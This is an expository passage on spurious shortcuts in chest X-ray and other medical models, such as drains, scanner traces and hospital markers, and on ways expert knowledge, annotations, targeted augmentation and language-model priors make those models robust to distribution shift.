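Radiographers often place a small metal letter in the picture to mark the left or right side of the body, and hospitals use different styles of letter. Kina and Petersen list hospital-specific markers among the documented shortcuts. Concern about moving models between hospitals predates their paper. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues tested networks on 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems.

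A token in an X-ray can indicate how common a disease is at the hospital where the image was taken, even though it shows nothing about the patient's lungs. Suppose that 30% of patients have pneumonia at one hospital and 5% at another, and that a shadow is twice as likely in a patient with pneumonia as in one without. The correct probability of pneumonia for a patient with the shadow is 46% at the first hospital and 10% at the second. A network that recognizes the tokens can give the correct probability at each hospital. But if a third hospital uses the first one's tokens and has the second one's pneumonia rate, the network will give 46% where 10% is correct.

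Scanner traces can behave the same way within one hospital. The PadChest X-rays come from a Spanish hospital that used scanners from two manufacturers. By Pedersen and colleagues' counts, 0.64% of the training images from the Philips scanners show a pneumothorax, compared with 0.08% from the other manufacturer's. For an enlarged heart, the shares are 9.3% and 8.7%. The scanner is therefore a strong clue to pneumothorax but gives almost no information about an enlarged heart. The counts don't show why, but staff may have sent emergency patients to one room, for example, and a radiographer who worked there could say whether that rule still applies.

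The COVID-19 datasets had a cruder problem: according to *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis* (2021), most published papers took their non-COVID-19 images from a collection of X-rays of children aged one to five in Guangzhou. If the COVID-19 patients are adults, a network can separate the classes by age, and it might then label nearly everyone in an adult ward as infected. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, showed that recent detectors relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease and failed in new hospitals.

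Later work looked for such cues in the data itself. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes networks that test whether one image property, such as sharpness, is enough to separate the classes. The tests revealed sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Four datasets are too few to show that the curators' expertise alone explains the difference. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) describes software that checks a large collection and flags images for a person to review. The paper also warns that adding more data does not necessarily help.

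### A clinician names the drain

Zhao and colleagues tested a model that an agent trained at a clinician's request. The clinician knew that chest drains are usually inserted after a pneumothorax is diagnosed, and asked the agent to make the model depend on them less. The training images had no drain labels, so the agent proposed training a separate drain detector on a small public dataset, and the clinician approved. The agent then balanced the training examples across combinations of drain and disease, and penalized the network for retaining information about drains.

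The partial correlation between the model's pneumothorax predictions and drains fell from 0.53 to 0.07. The share of false positives that came from images with drains fell from 40% to 19%, close to the 16% expected if drains played no role. Accuracy on patients without drains improved in all five test collections, three of which are shown here.

| Test collection | AUROC without drains, ordinary model | AUROC without drains, clinician-guided model |
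|---|---|---|
| SIIM-ACR | 0.817 | 0.861 |
| VinDr-CXR | 0.873 | 0.963 |
| Nagoya hospital | 0.701 | 0.898 |

The agent also wrote a usage guide that amounts to a target set in plain language. The intended patients include emergency patients with chest pain or breathlessness, and patients who have just had a procedure that might puncture a lung, before anyone inserts a drain. The guide excludes children and patients who already have a drain, for whom the model detects only 55% of cases.

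The guide is less clear about how to weigh missed cases against false alarms. The default threshold favors avoiding false alarms, and at that threshold the model detects 68% of pneumothoraces in patients without drains. Yet the guide describes a missed pneumothorax as more harmful than a false positive, which supports a lower threshold. A clinician has to resolve that conflict before anyone uses the model.

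This is good evidence that a model can improve once somebody names the right feature, but weaker evidence that clinicians will find such features on their own, because researchers had been writing about chest drains for years.

### Marking the diagram and asking about what is missing

A radiologist who expects the timing of treatment to vary can mark the drain as changeable on a causal diagram, as in the earlier aspirin example. The stable predictor then no longer uses the drain as evidence of disease, but it can still use the drain to interpret the rest of the X-ray. Kina and Petersen's correction has much the same effect because it cancels what the presence of a drain implies about the disease rate. Their results therefore give a rough estimate of how one such mark changes performance. The AUROC rises from 0.226 to 0.73 where the drain is misleading and falls from 0.995 to 0.73 where it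 is helpful.

A diagram can also show that the recorded data are not enough. Srivastava, Hashimoto and Liang (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Human Annotations*, add a variable that determines whether a case belongs to the training or the deployment data. If the inputs $x$ and some unrecorded variables $c$ together block every path in the diagram between that variable and the label $y$, then

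$$P_{\text{train}}(y\mid x,c) = P_{\text{deploy}}(y\mid x,c)$$

For example, obesity predicts heart disease in the general population but may mislead at a clinic full of smokers, who are often thin but still at high risk. Once we account for smoking, obesity predicts heart disease in both places.

Since nobody recorded $c$, Srivastava and colleagues asked people to guess it. Annotators saw each training input with its label and described in their own words what else might explain the label. The target set then consists of every subpopulation above a minimum size that one could select using the inputs and these explanations. The trained model needs only the inputs, so nobody has to annotate new cases.

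In one experiment, researchers turned some handwritten digits upside down and partly covered others. About 10% of the training images were upside down, but all the test images were. Crowdworkers described what they thought had happened to each training image. Training on their descriptions gave 48% accuracy, compared with 43% for ERM and 52% with the true transformations. When the researchers shuffled the descriptions among the images, accuracy fell to 42%, so the gain came from the content of the descriptions.

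The second test was to predict whether a New York police stop led to an arrest, using training data mainly from Manhattan and test data from Brooklyn. Annotations raised accuracy from 60.5% to 62%. The annotators weren't told that location mattered, and they mostly wrote about things like racism, drugs and weapons. Those remarks still helped because they carried some information about the borough.

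The annotators in both tests were crowdworkers. A radiologist could presumably add more useful remarks to an X-ray, such as "taken at the bedside because the patient could not stand," but these experiments don't measure how much that would help.

### Estimating how likely each feature is to shift

Some specialists can't draw a causal diagram but can say which entries in a record are unreliable. Sun, Justin and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed-feature Logistic Regression Robust to Distribution Shifts*, convert such estimates into a Wasserstein ball where some features are cheaper to change than others. Labels stay fixed. For a feature with $k$ categories, the specialist estimates the probability $\rho$ that an entry will remain the same after deployment. The cost of changing it is

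$$\delta = \ln\frac{\rho\,(k-1)}{1-\rho}$$

For a numerical feature, the specialist gives a range of $\pm u$ and the probability $\rho$ that the shift will stay within it. Each unit of change then counts as a distance of $-\ln(1-\rho)/u$. The developer sets the ball's radius to $-\ln\theta$, so a $\theta$ near 1 allows almost no shift and a smaller $\theta$ allows more.

Suppose a hospital's table records each patient's sex and whether they have a drain. If a radiologist estimates that the drain entry has a 60% chance of staying the same, the penalty for changing it is $\ln 1.5 = 0.41$. If the entry for sex has a 99% chance of staying the same, its penalty is $\ln 99 = 4.60$. At $\theta = 0.9$ the radius is 0.105, so the set includes distributions where up to 26% of the drain entries change, but at most 2.3% of the entries for sex. If a yes-or-no feature has a 50% chance of staying the same,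 the penalty is zero, so the feature can change freely and the minimax predictor drops it.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on 13 public datasets, with 5,000 artificially shifted test sets for each setting. Compared with a ball that treats all features alike, it reduced average calibration error by up to 36% and worst-case calibration error by up to 42%, and raised worst-case AUROC by up to 48%. These are the largest gains rather than typical ones. The main tests drew their shifts from the same probabilities used as input to the method, and no specialist supplied an estimate.

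They also tested the method with wrong estimates, lowering all the true probabilities by 0.1 or 0.2, raising them by 0.1, or moving each one at random by up to 0.2. The method remained robust overall. A very small radius gave little protection, while a very large one made the model too cautious and less accurate. The errors in the estimates never exceeded 0.2, so the tests don't cover a specialist who is nearly certain that a feature will stay the same when it is about to reverse.

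### Randomizing only what experts name

A developer can also build the target set into the training data. In *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) alter training examples to randomize the features that experts consider misleading while preserving useful ones. For X-rays, this could mean changing the contrast or pasting in different side markers without altering the lungs.

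In tissue slides from different hospitals, stain color depends on the laboratory, while cell shape helps identify tumors. Randomizing only the stain color gave 90.5% accuracy at new hospitals, compared with 75.3% for the best competing method.

Gao and colleagues' other two tasks show why the choice of features matters. In camera-trap pictures, background details are misleading, but the habitat is useful because elephants don't live in Guatemalan forests. The researchers therefore pasted each animal only onto backgrounds from cameras that had also recorded its species. For bird calls, they mixed each call only with background noise from the same region. They repeated both experiments without these restrictions. The scores are for new cameras and microphones. They combine precision and recall and weight every species equally.

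| Training data | Camera traps | Bird calls |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 30.2 | 27.8 |
| All backgrounds randomized | 34.7 | 33.7 |
| Backgrounds randomized within habitat or region | 36.5 | 37.8 |

An expert who labeled the whole background spurious would still have improved the model, but would have given up 1.8 points on the animals and 4.1 on the birds.

The alterations helped less when the starting model was stronger. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a large version of CLIP, the alterations raised accuracy on tissue slides from 96.0% to 97.1% and the camera-trap score from 43.5 to 45.5. Large-scale pretraining may already provide some of the robustness that the alterations add.

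### When specialists disagree, overlook a shift or can't see the feature

None of these studies measured how often specialists disagree about a target set. If two radiologists disagree about when patients receive drains, they can resolve it by checking the hospital's records. If they disagree about which failures matter more, whoever is responsible for the model has to decide, because checking records won't resolve it.

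When radiologists' forecasts conflict, the developer can calculate how much each possible mistake would add to the log loss. Suppose one radiologist expects a cue to agree with the label at least 80% of the time and another expects at least 60%. With the numbers from the shape-and-color example, planning for 80% when the truth is 60% adds 0.084, and planning for 60% when the truth is 80% adds 0.071, so the choice matters little. If the true figure could be 10%, planning for 80% would risk a much larger increase, as calculated earlier, so the more pessimistic forecast deserves much more weight.

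Overlooked shifts are a more serious problem. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some misleading patterns are hard even for experienced clinicians to detect. Removing a known cue can also make a model rely more on an unknown one, as Khani and Liang found with earrings and hair color. DeGrave and colleagues warn that even good performance on external data doesn't prove that a model uses medically relevant signs, and a second hospital may have the same misleading cue as the first. Searches such as OODSelect, which found X-rays on which generally better models do worse, can at least give a radiologist specific images to examine.

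Specialists also depend on labels that may be wrong. Pedersen and colleagues checked five X-rays without a pneumothorax that an automatic detector had labeled as having no drain, and three of them showed a drain. In their test data, 63% of pneumothorax patients have a drain, compared with 46% of the others according to the detector. The odds ratio is about 2.1, just above the 1.9 at which Kina and Petersen's correction would start to help. If just 4% of the "no drain" labels among patients without a pneumothorax were wrong, the ratio would fall below 1.9. This is only an illustration, because the threshold comes from a different network and dataset, but a small labeling error could reverse the advice.

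Errors in human annotations have a more gradual effect. When Srivastava and colleagues shuffled between 2% and 75% of their annotations, accuracy fell roughly linearly, so partly wrong annotations still had some value.

Another objection is that a radiologist can't inspect what a network has learned. Pedersen and colleagues tried to inspect MedCLIP by attaching a simple classifier to each of its stages. Confidence about drains diverged only in the late stages, as it had for small, localized cues in earlier experiments. For the two makes of scanner, they couldn't tell whether the network was responding to image noise or to a letter "R" in the corner of one manufacturer's images.

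A specialist can test for a suspected feature without finding it inside the network. To compare results for patients with and without drains, the specialist only needs to know who had one. Zhao and colleagues also checked which part of each image most influenced the prediction. In one collection, the most influential point fell on the collapsed area 17.8 times as often as expected by chance.

### What language models can supply

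Interviewing specialists takes time, and language models have learned from much of the medical literature. In *What LLMs Know but Don't Say*, Rezaeimanesh, Thind and colleagues (2026) tested whether their knowledge helps when training data are unrepresentative. For each feature, they gave a language model ten unfinished sentences, such as "The impact of age on income is," and compared the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word. They used the average result as a starting guess for the feature's weight in a regression, and the variation across sentences as the uncertainty of that guess.

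They removed parts of the population from the training data of 15 datasets, then measured how much of the lost performance the guesses recovered. The average was 42% if any harm is counted as zero, and about 34% if harm is included. On a bank's marketing data, for example, the guesses made performance worse by 131% of the original loss.

The method did well where general knowledge applies. It recovered 84% of the loss in predicting income and 46% in diagnosing kidney disease. It failed for a power plant, where the language model guessed a plausible direction for the effect of temperature but the wrong size for that plant. A neutral starting guess reduced the squared error from 515 to 24, while the language model's guess reduced it only to 510.

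Spurious features often depend on local facts of the same kind. A language model may have learned that drains follow a pneumothorax diagnosis, but it would need a particular hospital's records to determine when that hospital inserts them. The experiments used open models with at most 27 billion parameters. The leading models of late 2026 probably have more medical knowledge, but they would still need those records. The method also estimates how features affect the label, but not which of those effects will change.

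In Zhao and colleagues' study, a clinician warned about drains, and the agent contributed technical knowledge. It proposed the drain detector and told another clinician that chest X-rays show the boundaries of the heart's chambers too poorly to trace. A language model could plausibly draft a list of suspect features for a radiologist to check against local practice, but the hospital would still have to say where it plans to use the X-ray model and which mistakes it is willing to risk.
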